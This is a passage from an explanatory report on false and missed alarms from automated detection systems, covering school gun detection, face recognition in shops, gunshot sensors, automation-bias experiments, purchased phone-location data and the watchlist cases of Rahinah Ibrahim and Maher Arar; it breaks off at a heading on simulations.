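The Baltimore County figures cover only objects that the software flagged, so they don't include guns it missed. On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school had Omnilert's gun detection on its cameras, under a $1 million contract that the Nashville school board had approved in 2023, but the system raised no alarm about his handgun before he fired.

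The reason the system did not detect the gun is disputed. According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the weapon had not been visible because of where the shooter and the gun were, and that this was not a failure to recognise a firearm. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports, citing a later lawsuit, that a district spokesman said the shooter had not been close enough for an accurate reading. No software can detect a gun that is out of every camera's sight, but if a gun is in view and too far away to detect, that is a limit of the product, which a school needs to know about when it decides where to put cameras and whether to rely on them.

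In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student wounded by the gunman, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that camera placement, distance, angle and lighting could cause it to miss a gun. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports that he also claims Omnilert added warnings about "false alerts" to its website only after the shooting. He further alleges that it removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability". Even if Omnilert made these changes, they would not prove that it had hidden anything before.

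David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, doubts that schools need faster alarms. He told Ars Technica that he had never seen a school shooting in which nobody was notified, and that the money spent on the software could have paid for a counsellor. His objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly, because a camera can detect a gun only once a student has taken it out.

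It is unclear whether a stricter alert threshold would have spared Allen at Kenwood, or whether a looser one would have detected the gunman at Antioch. The software reportedly gave the picture of Allen a score of 90%, so a threshold strict enough to exclude it might also have excluded many real guns. At Antioch, a looser threshold could have helped only if a camera had the handgun in view.

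## False and missed alarms from homes, shops and street cameras

### Burglar alarms and verified response

False burglar alarms are among the best-measured alarms because police have counted them for decades. *False Burglar Alarms* (second edition, 2007), Rana Sampson's guide for the US Justice Department, reports that American police answered about 36 million alarms in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion. Between 94% and 98% were false. Pets, badly fitted sensors and owners who enter the wrong code cause many false alarms. The true share may be a little lower, because police can record an alarm as false when a burglar fled without leaving a trace.

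Some cities now use verified response, under which police respond to an alarm only if a witness, guard, camera or microphone provides some sign of a break-in. Panic buttons are usually exempt. Salt Lake City adopted the rule in late 2000, and the number of alarm calls its officers attended fell by about 90%. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan concluded in a 2020 study that burglaries there fell too.

Seattle's police received about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% of them, at most about 520, led to an arrest or a crime report. Since October 2024 they have not sent officers to an alarm without supporting evidence. Under this rule, police will miss some of these crimes when nobody sees or hears the burglar. The rule also moves work from police to guards and householders, who may walk in on a burglary.

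### Watches, home cameras and a medical pendant

Recent phones and watches call the emergency services when their sensors detect what looks like a car crash. The device first sounds a warning and counts down so that the owner can cancel, but skiers in thick clothing often don't notice. Matt Richtel reported in the *New York Times* in February 2023 that the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, had received 185 automatic crash calls in ten days that January. In Nagano, Japan, the Kita-Alps fire department counted 134 false calls among 919 emergency calls (15%) over about five weeks that winter, and blamed most of them on skiers' iPhones. Neither count gives the share of crash alerts that were false.

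Dispatchers usually phone back and close the call if the skier answers. If nobody answers, they have to send someone to look. The feature has also saved people who could not have called for help themselves, including a couple whose car fell into a canyon near Los Angeles in December 2022.

Home cameras have begun to describe in words what they see. A *Wall Street Journal* story, republished by Hindustan Times as *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, describes some of their errors. A Houston woman's Wyze camera alerted her at work that her neighbour's house was on fire, but it had mistaken a car's brake lights for flames. Another system reported a person jumping from a roof when the owner had only stood up quickly. Wyze and Ring said their descriptions may sometimes be wrong and are improving, but the story includes no error rate from either company. One couple tested for missed alarms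 by having the husband stand on the porch in a horror-clown mask. The camera reported a person "standing on the porch and looking around".

These mistakes did little harm because the owners could look at the video. The Houston woman watched hers before she called anyone. If a camera sent only the words "house on fire" to a feed like the one in Lena's city, the next system would have nothing to check them against.

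On 19 November 2011, the medical alert pendant of Kenneth Chamberlain Sr., a 68-year-old former Marine with a heart condition, went off in his flat in White Plains, New York, apparently by accident. The alert company got no answer at first and asked the police to check on him. Chamberlain then told the company's operator and the officers at his door that he was fine. The operator tried to cancel the call, but the officers insisted on seeing him. After more than an hour they broke down the door and used a Taser and beanbag rounds, and one of them shot him dead. Police said he had come at them with a knife, which his family disputed. A grand jury brought no charges.

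Unlike Lena's cancellation, Chamberlain's reached the police while they were still outside, but they did not accept it. Officers have some reason to doubt "I'm fine" through a closed door, since the speaker may be confused or under threat. But these officers had come because a man might be ill, and nothing in the original alarm suggested he was dangerous. The danger they later reported arose in a confrontation that their visit had started.

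A San Francisco father photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in August 2022. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child abuse. A Google employee reviewed the flag and let it stand. The company closed his account and reported him to the national clearinghouse for such material, and the police obtained a warrant for everything in the account. A detective concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach the father by phone or email because Google had cut off both. The father sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account.

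Google made more than 620,000 such reports in 2021, and nobody has published the share that were wrong. Irish figures give some idea of the error rate across the industry. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Ireland's police received 4,192 referrals through the same clearinghouse in 2020, confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The rest fell into neither group, some because they held too little information to act on. The confirmed referrals are a reason for caution about switching such scanning off.

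### Face recognition in shops

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to protect customers from errors by the face-recognition software it had used in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers with pictures of tens of thousands of people whom staff suspected of theft or other trouble, and alerted employees when it found a match. Many of the pictures were of poor quality. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles. After another false match, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

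Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, but it accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had never tested the software's accuracy or tracked how often it was wrong. That is why the number of false matches is known only as "thousands", with no total number of matches from which to calculate an error rate.

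British shops have since adopted similar systems. On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, was waiting for staff to approve his purchase of alcohol at a self-service till in Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, London. Two managers told him that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week, and made him leave. As he looked back, he saw his face on a monitor, ringed in red. Sainsbury's apologised the next day and suspended the system at that store. It blamed "human error, not the facial recognition technology", according to LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch*.

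IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos* reports that the supplier, Facewatch, said its software had correctly recognised somebody else and staff then approached the wrong man. If so, the ring may only have meant that the camera had detected a face. According to the same article, an alert can stay on a staff device for up to an hour. By then the person in the picture may have left, and an employee looking for him has to match the face again, by eye, among strangers. Managers at the Elephant and Castle branch had made the same kind of mistake in January, when they ordered Warren Rajah out. Facewatch later confirmed that he was not in its database.

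Sainsbury's told customers that the system has "a 99.98 per cent accuracy rate" and that a trained manager reviews every match. The number of errors this implies depends on whether the rate applies to alerts or to all faces scanned. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts to British retailers between January and June, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*. If 0.02% of those were wrong, about 59 people were wrongly flagged in six months. If the rate applies to every face scanned, it means 200 errors per million shoppers. Facewatch accepts neither reading and describes the remaining 0.02% as a tolerance band that further checks remove before an alert reaches staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*. On any of these readings, the figure excludes mistakes made after an alert reaches staff,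 so the cases of Arnold and Rajah do not count as errors.

The chain is going ahead with installation in about 150 more stores. By its own figures, theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% at its first two trial stores, and 92% of identified offenders did not come back, though they may have gone to other shops. A watchlist also cannot flag anyone who is not on it, including most first-time offenders.

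### Plate readers, face matches and gunshot sensors

In April 2024, a plate reader in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2 on Brandon Upchurch's pickup truck and matched it to a stolen vehicle. Police stopped him at gunpoint, and a police dog bit him. Jason Potts, a police officer in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018 that 37% of the alerts from fixed readers in a trial there were misreads. These misreads would be a far smaller share of all the plates the cameras read. An officer can catch a misread in seconds by comparing the number in the alert with the plate on the car.

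*Innocent Couple Confused When Armed Cops Surround Their Home* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a false alarm in Lexington, Kentucky, that occurred even though the camera network misread nothing. The victim of a road-rage assault had not seen the attacker's plate clearly but was fairly confident of the vehicle's make, model and colour. Police searched the network for vehicles of that description and found Will Penn's truck. At four in the morning, they surrounded his house with guns drawn while his 94-year-old grandmother was inside. An officer explained that the wanted vehicle was "nearly identical to yours", but Penn had an alibi. A description like that fits every truck of the same model and colour, so its strength as evidence depends on how many there are nearby.

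Face-recognition software wrongly linked Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after her grandchildren, and she spent five months in jail before her release on 24 December 2025, according to a Salon essay by two University of Virginia researchers. They argue that people treat the probabilities such systems produce as certainties. Five months was enough time for someone to check where she had been on the dates of the frauds.

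The most complete counts of alarm outcomes come from gunshot sensors. ShotSpotter, a company that places microphones around cities, alerts police when its software and staff classify a noise as gunfire. Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9%. Officers had also begun to cite the number of alerts in an area when explaining why they had stopped or searched someone there. An unconfirmed alert could therefore help justify stopping or searching someone who was nearby weeks later.

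ShotSpotter replied that the report did not question its accuracy, which it put at 97%, with a false-positive rate below 0.5%. A shot can be real even if officers find no casing, victim or witness, so the 9% does not mean that 91% of the alerts were wrong. But the 97% is based largely on errors that police departments chose to report, and an officer who finds an empty street cannot tell whether the alert was wrong. The accuracy of the alerts is somewhere between 9% and 97%, and these figures don't allow a much closer estimate. A 2024 audit by New York's comptroller distinguished more clearly between false alerts and unconfirmed ones.

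| System | Alerts counted | Share confirmed | What the rest include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarms, Seattle, 2023 | About 13,000 | Under 4% led to an arrest or crime report | User errors, faulty sensors, perhaps burglars who left no trace |
| Abuse-image referrals, Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 20% were abuse material | 11% false positives; others unusable or not illegal |
| Gunshot sensors, Chicago, 2020–21 | 50,176 | 9% had evidence of a gun crime | Other noises, shots without evidence, 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome |
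| Gunshot sensors, New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% were confirmed shootings | 82% unconfirmed, 5% judged unfounded |

Each city or agency used a different test for "confirmed", so the table cannot be used to rank the systems. In all four rows, though, most alerts led to nothing that the police could confirm.

### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

None of these counts includes missed alarms. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a staff member at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account nearly eight months earlier without telling the police.

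O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Its system for catching banned users who return missed a second account of Van Rootselaar's, which the company found only after police released her name.

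Accounts of the review differ. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Fortune (2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Its complaint alleges that the reviewers judged her a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the company's leaders refused (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*). If the province is right, the human check worked but the leaders overruled it, whereas on OpenAI's account the check applied too high a threshold.

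Outsiders cannot yet settle this because most of the conversations are not public. OpenAI gave them to the police after the shooting but has refused to give them to the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (paNOW, 2026).

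OpenAI at first defended its caution by telling the *Globe and Mail* that referring users to police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson. Given what happened to Chamberlain, that is a serious argument. But closing an account only stops a person from using one product. In effect, the company could either do that or send the police, and had no milder way of getting somebody to talk to the user.

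OpenAI has since changed how it applies the rule more than how it words it. In August 2025, Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's stated policy allowed reviewers to report imminent threats to others to the police. O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 said the company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, means or time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the June 2025 account. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company would not give a date for the change. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps the phrase "imminent and credible risk" but repeats that reviewers should apply it flexibly, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. Altman apologised to the town that month. The company has promised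 direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026, or about two a day. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the people referred were dangerous. The missed-alarm rate is even harder to calculate because it depends on the number of dangerous users the company did not refer, most of whom may never be identified. The company's first regular safety report is due in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

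Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that British Columbia's lawsuit claims "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. It might have, but officers who visited in June 2025, eight months before the attack, might also have found nothing they could act on.

### Experiments on people who check alarms

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. Eighty students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the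 time, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate. In a later experiment by the same group, two people working together did no better than one.

Professionals make errors similar to those of students in a simulator, though the students may care less. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

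People checking face matches can make mistakes even when they don't defer to the software. White and colleagues (2015) gave people a passport-style photo and a short list of similar faces that software had picked from a large database, and asked whether the same person was in the list. With adult faces, participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who did this for a living were no better than students, although specially trained examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. A shop manager who gets an alert on a phone lacks the examiners' training and time.

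Automation bias makes people trust an alarm too much, but frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to those odds, so people in the 25% group ignored most alarms, including most of the real ones. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and found that 87% of the patient-monitor alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had recently had more of these unnecessary alarms. The study was observational, so busier shifts may explain part of the delay.

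Frequent false alarms do not always make people respond less. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 collision warnings, nearly half of which were false, given to American air traffic controllers. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false warnings responded less. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, so they do not have to rely on the warning alone.

### When a human check stops an error

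Human checks stopped some of these errors. Dispatchers phoned skiers and learned that they were fine, three officials in Baltimore County looked at a picture and cancelled the alert, and a San Francisco detective read the file and cleared the father. They all either used information that the alert did not contain or looked at the evidence behind it. The officers in Toledo could have done the same by reading the plate. A check adds little if the person only approves what the screen already shows, and the experiments suggest that a second approver would not help much.

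Whoever acts next must also follow the decision. Google kept the father's account closed after the detective had cleared him, and the officers in White Plains did not accept the operator's cancellation.

Whether a human check reduces harm depends partly on how dangerous the check is. In both White Plains and Lexington, the check was a visit by armed police, who went to find out whether a man was ill in the first case and whether a truck was the right one in the second. A phone call or a daytime visit by one officer could have answered the Lexington question at much less risk to the family, although an armed suspect would have had more chance to escape or shoot.

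These cases can't show how often human checks succeed, because an error that somebody catches rarely becomes news. They also mostly involve one system and the people who use it. The San Francisco father's case involved three organisations, but only one piece of software had judged his photographs. The experiments described here gave people one aid or one kind of alarm at a time, so they don't show how much more readily someone like Lena's dispatcher would accept an error that two machines seem to share.

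## Advertising data, watchlists and errors copied between agencies

The screening system that sent police after Lena relied partly on location data from advertising. Outside the scenario, American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies have bought such data for years, and advisers to the intelligence agencies described the practice in a report that the government later partly released. The best public evidence of how a mistaken suspicion spreads between agencies comes from the older cases of Rahinah Ibrahim and Maher Arar, in which investigators made the original errors on paper.

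### From a phone to an agency

Most smartphones carry an advertising identifier, a string of characters that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. If the owner lets a weather app use the phone's location, that location can reach other companies in two ways. The app may include another company's code, called a software development kit, that sends the identifier and coordinates to that company. The app may also sell advertising space by auction. Each time a space opens up, an exchange sends a description of the phone, often including its identifier and location, to many potential advertisers, who bid within a fraction of a second. The losing bidders receive the description too.

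Data brokers collect information from both routes. In December 2024 the FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of keeping data from advertising auctions it had not won. According to the complaint, the company collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020.

An agency can then buy the data, or a subscription to them. The ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022), a panel reporting to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), quoted what the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had told Congress a year earlier. The DIA was paying another agency to buy smartphone location data from around the world. The vendor did not mark which data came from phones in the United States, so the DIA identified those data itself and stored them in a separate database. Its staff needed approval from lawyers, compliance officials and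 senior leaders to search that database, and received it five times in two and a half years.

Few searches and three approvals amount to fairly tight control, but the advisers found that the intelligence agencies as a whole lacked a full record of the data they were buying. Attempts to compile one from procurement files had failed, so the advisers' first recommendation was a catalogue. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, written for a privacy campaign group that had requested the report, stresses that the agencies also did not know what they were doing with the data. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone-location data without completing the required privacy assessments, and that one employee had used the data to track co-workers.

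### What the data reveal and how they mislead

Location records can reveal who owns a phone even when they are tied only to an advertising identifier with no name attached. A phone that is at one address overnight and another during working hours probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. The advisers cite a 2019 *New York Times* investigation in which reporters obtained 50 billion location records from more than 12 million phones. The reporters began identifying owners within minutes, and they followed President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone. The same kind of data could identify everyone who attended a protest.

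The data can also be wrong. A phone's satellite positioning is typically accurate to about five metres under an open sky and less accurate among tall buildings. This error hardly matters to a retailer that wants to advertise to people nearby, but it could determine whether the data show Lena beside the government building or inside it.

Some locations are only guesses based on a device's internet address. Kashmir Hill reported in Fusion in 2016 that MaxMind, a company that matches internet addresses to places, had given the same coordinates to more than 600 million addresses it could place only somewhere in the United States. The coordinates, near the middle of the country, fell on a farm in Kansas. For years, police and federal agents visited the residents looking for thieves, runaways and suicidal veterans. MaxMind used the coordinates to mean "somewhere in the country", but its customers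 treated them as a specific location. The technical standard for advertising auctions has optional fields for how a location was obtained and how accurate it is. A broker that sells only the coordinates leaves out the information a buyer would need to spot a guess.

Accurate location data may still be linked to the wrong person, because families share tablets and people lend or sell their phones. Brokers also sell inferred categories, such as age group or an interest in sport. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested more than 90 categories from 19 brokers in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019). Depending on the test, buying a category improved the chance of reaching someone with a given attribute by an average of 0% to 77% over choosing people at random. An advertiser can profit from a modest improvement across a million people, but the category is weak evidence about any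 one of them.

This evidence does not show how often agencies act against the wrong person because of advertising data, and it includes no case in which marketing, home and mall systems jointly set off a national-security response. Such a case could also be hard to recognise. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that American border officials had used purchased phone data to detect people moving through a smuggling tunnel that ended in a closed fast-food restaurant in Arizona. Police records attributed the owner's arrest to a routine traffic stop. The data seem to have been right, but a person wrongly stopped in the same way might never learn that phone data had led to the stop.

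### The agencies' case, and the limits on buying

Foreign governments can buy the same data, and the American agencies told the ODNI panel that they would be at a serious disadvantage without it. Buying data can also be cheaper and less dangerous than sending a spy. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if the agency had collected some of this information by traditional methods, "we'd keep it in a safe", according to The Record. He was praising the information's value, but his remark also supports restricting who can buy it.

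In Lena's case, the agencies' most relevant argument is that more data can prevent mistakes. Homeland Security analysts told the panel that a commercial identity database helped them identify people and reduced the risk of misidentification. An employment record might have explained at once why Lena's phone was beside a government building every working day. But that benefit depends on somebody looking for an innocent explanation, which may not happen in a system that collects data only to find threats.

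American law is more lenient when agencies buy information than when they demand it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The DIA told Congress that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it buys. The advisers took no position on whether that was correct, but they rejected the idea that information is harmless because anyone can buy it. In May 2024, ODNI (2024) accepted that data "perceived as not especially sensitive" could raise serious concerns when combined.

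Lawmakers and regulators have only partly restricted government purchases of commercial data. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. Montana passed a similar state law in 2025. The FTC's settlement with the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold data to government agencies, restricts sales of sensitive location data but makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Agencies continued to buy data. The Intercept reported in May 2025 that the intelligence agencies were planning a single portal for commercial data, and 404 Media reported that autumn that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought access to a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones.

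These measures mostly concern privacy, though the ODNI panel also said agencies should consider the quality of the vendor and its data before buying. A firmer rule would require vendors to supply the source and margin of error for every location, and agencies to keep both with the record.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect who was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University. The form listed several watchlists, and ticking a box meant that the person should *not* go on that list. Kelley read it the other way round. As Alsup (2014), in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, found after a trial, he had wanted her on a list for officials who issue visas, a list for extra screening at airports, and two lists that went to Canada and Australia. He kept her off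 all four and put her on the no-fly list and a border-inspection system instead. (The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred* notes that a professional association she belonged to had a name similar to that of a terrorist group. Judge Alsup did not find that Kelley had confused them.)

On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She had asked for a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours, until a Homeland Security official told her she was off the no-fly list. She flew the next day. Two months later, she tried to return to the United States from Malaysia to see her thesis adviser, who was very ill, but could not board. The State Department had revoked her visa.

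Taking Ibrahim's name off one list did not restore her ability to travel. The no-fly list draws on a central database of known and suspected terrorists, which also supplies other lists, according to an appeals-court opinion reproduced by the Justice Department. The trial judge compared the spread of such entries to "a bad credit report that will never go away". According to the trial ruling, an official asked in February 2006 for Ibrahim's removal from all watchlists because she had no link to terrorism. Her name was removed from the central database that September, restored in March 2007, removed again in May and restored in October 2009. That December a consular officer refused her a new visa and wrote "Terrorist" on the form.

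It is uncertain how much of this the wrong boxes caused. Alsup called them the start of all Ibrahim's problems, in a passage quoted by Papers, Please! (2014), a website on travellers' rights. But Kelley had meant to put her on the visa list, so she might also have lost her visa if he had completed the form correctly, though she probably would not have been arrested. The 2009 entry had a separate basis. McManis Faulkner's *Unsealed Decision in Nation's First "No-Fly List" Trial* (2014), a statement by Ibrahim's lawyers, says the government used a secret exception to its normal standard of reasonable suspicion for listing people. The reasons for using the exception remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were sound.

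Ibrahim sued in January 2006. At the trial almost eight years later, the government conceded that she posed no threat to national security. Kelley had learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. On the first day of the trial, Ibrahim's American-born daughter could not board a flight to San Francisco to testify because of another government error, which officials corrected quickly.

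Alsup ordered the government to correct the 2004 mistake in all its lists and records, and to certify that it had done so for "every single government watchlist and database". He pointed out that this would reveal no classified information. The rule for cancelled flags proposed for Lena's city similarly requires confirmation. The order did not give Ibrahim a visa, and correcting the 2004 error could not remove an entry made later on secret grounds.

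### Maher Arar and the missing caveats

Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, came to the attention of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in October 2001, when officers watching Abdullah Almalki saw the two men meet at an Ottawa café and talk for 20 minutes in the rain. Arar had also named Almalki as an emergency contact on a rental application. The Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006) found it reasonable to look into him after that. The police regarded him as a "person of interest" who might know something useful, never as a suspect.

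The RCMP described him very differently to American agencies. In late October 2001 it asked US Customs to watch for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, calling them "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement". The police had no information to support this description of either of them. The officer in charge later suggested moving "suspected" to the start of the phrase, so that it would call the couple only suspected extremists. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the inquiry, replied that there was no basis for that suspicion either. More than 30,000 officials had access to the American system that received the request.

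RCMP policy required officers to screen information for relevance and reliability before sharing it, and to attach a caveat, a written restriction on who could use the information and for what. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officers passed on new information-sharing arrangements by word of mouth. The investigators, few of whom had experience of national-security work, understood that "caveats were down" and that they did not have to screen anything. In April 2002 they gave the Americans their entire database, including the letter about Arar and Mazigh, on three compact discs.

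American officials detained Arar on 26 September 2002, when he changed planes in New York. That day the RCMP faxed questions for him, along with a false statement that he had been near Washington on the day of the 2001 attacks. The RCMP also reported that he had refused an interview and then suddenly left Canada. In fact he had agreed to an interview on conditions the police did not accept, and had left five months later.

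On 4 October the RCMP sent an accurate reply that carried a caveat and acknowledged that the police could not link Arar to al-Qaeda. But nobody withdrew the earlier description or extended the caveat to the earlier material. Three days later the US immigration service declared him a member of al-Qaeda and ordered his removal. He was flown to Jordan and driven to Syria, where military intelligence officers tortured him. Syria released him after almost a year.

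O'Connor concluded that the American authorities very likely relied on RCMP information when they detained and removed Arar. He found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in either decision. The United States declined to give evidence, so he could not determine whether the request to US Customs had made any difference.

The suspicion also returned to Canada. In November 2002 the foreign ministry received a summary of a statement Arar had made in Syrian custody. It passed the summary to the RCMP and the Canadian intelligence service without warning them that the statement probably resulted from torture, and some officials became more suspicious of him. This resembles the loop in Julier and Uhlmann's military example.

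O'Connor made 23 recommendations. They included central oversight of information sharing, independent review, and a ban on supplying information where there is a credible risk that it will contribute to torture. Two of them concern the route by which the label spread:

- The RCMP should screen everything it shares for relevance, reliability and accuracy, and define "suspect" and "person of interest" in its manual.
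- It should never share information in a national-security investigation without a written caveat that names the permitted users and uses. The caveat should also explain how to ask for wider permission.

Caveats and screening address different errors. A caveat would not have made the description of Arar true, and screening alone would not have stopped another agency from using accurate information to deport him. Lena's welfare concern was accurate when the home AI posted it, so it needed a caveat more than screening.

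O'Connor acknowledged that caveats are usually not legally binding and can only reduce the risk of misuse. He also strongly supported sharing information between countries. The American commission on the 2001 attacks had blamed missed warnings on agencies' resistance to sharing, and a rule that made officers afraid to share anything would cause more missed warnings. His recommendations would add some delay, but a colleague with the file could have caught most of the RCMP's errors about Arar in an afternoon.

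### Correcting a record that others have copied

In both cases the accusation was short and easy to copy, while the doubt about it took explaining. RCMP officers testified that they had told their American counterparts in meetings that Arar was only a person of interest. They may have, but anyone who later opened the file would have found the letter but no record of what was said in the meetings. O'Connor observed that written labels tend to stick to a person and spread, and that people tend to take police officers' statements at face value.

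A correction also needs a sender and a recipient willing to act on it. Kelley could not correct an error he did not know about, and the RCMP did not withdraw its description when it had the opportunity. The recipient may have its own reasons to keep the entry. In 2007 the Canadian government apologised to Arar and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars, but the United States refused repeated Canadian requests to take him off its watchlist, according to IRPP's *Arar*, an article from a Canadian policy institute. Officials risk very little by leaving an innocent person on the list, but they can expect blame if they remove someone who later carries out an attack. The mall in Lena's city has a low threshold for passing on flags for a similar reason.

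Audits suggest that outdated entries were common when Ibrahim was trying to clear her name. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed a sample of FBI terrorism investigations. In the closed investigations, the FBI had failed to remove people from the watchlist in 8% of cases and had removed them late in 72%. In 15% of all the investigations reviewed, it had failed to list people it should have listed. A rule that only made it easier to remove names would not have fixed these omissions. The figures are too old to show much about the watchlist now.

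A traveller who suspects a watchlist error can apply to a Homeland Security redress programme. For years the replies did not reveal whether the person was on a list. Ibrahim received one stating that the government had changed her records if a change was warranted. Alsup found that the procedure gave her too little chance to challenge the listing, and another federal court reached a similar conclusion in a separate case in 2014. The government changed the procedure in 2015, but only for American citizens and permanent residents, which excludes Ibrahim. Those who cannot board a plane can now learn whether they are on the no-fly list, and in some cases why.

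Removal from a watchlist may not be permanent. The US government took Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, off the no-fly list in 2016 while he was suing over his listing, and then argued that his case was over. It promised not to list him again based on the information it then had. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue, because the promise did not rule out putting him back on the list for similar conduct in the future.

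## Simulations and experiments with conflicting city services and AI agents

In a simulated city or a laboratory, researchers can run the same situation many times, with and without a safeguard. They can't rerun a real event, such as the evening at Kenwood High School, to see what would have happened if the cancellation had reached the dispatcher. However, they have mostly chosen to simulate traffic and computer code, where failures are easier to measure than in situations where a person is under suspicion.

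### How often city services clash

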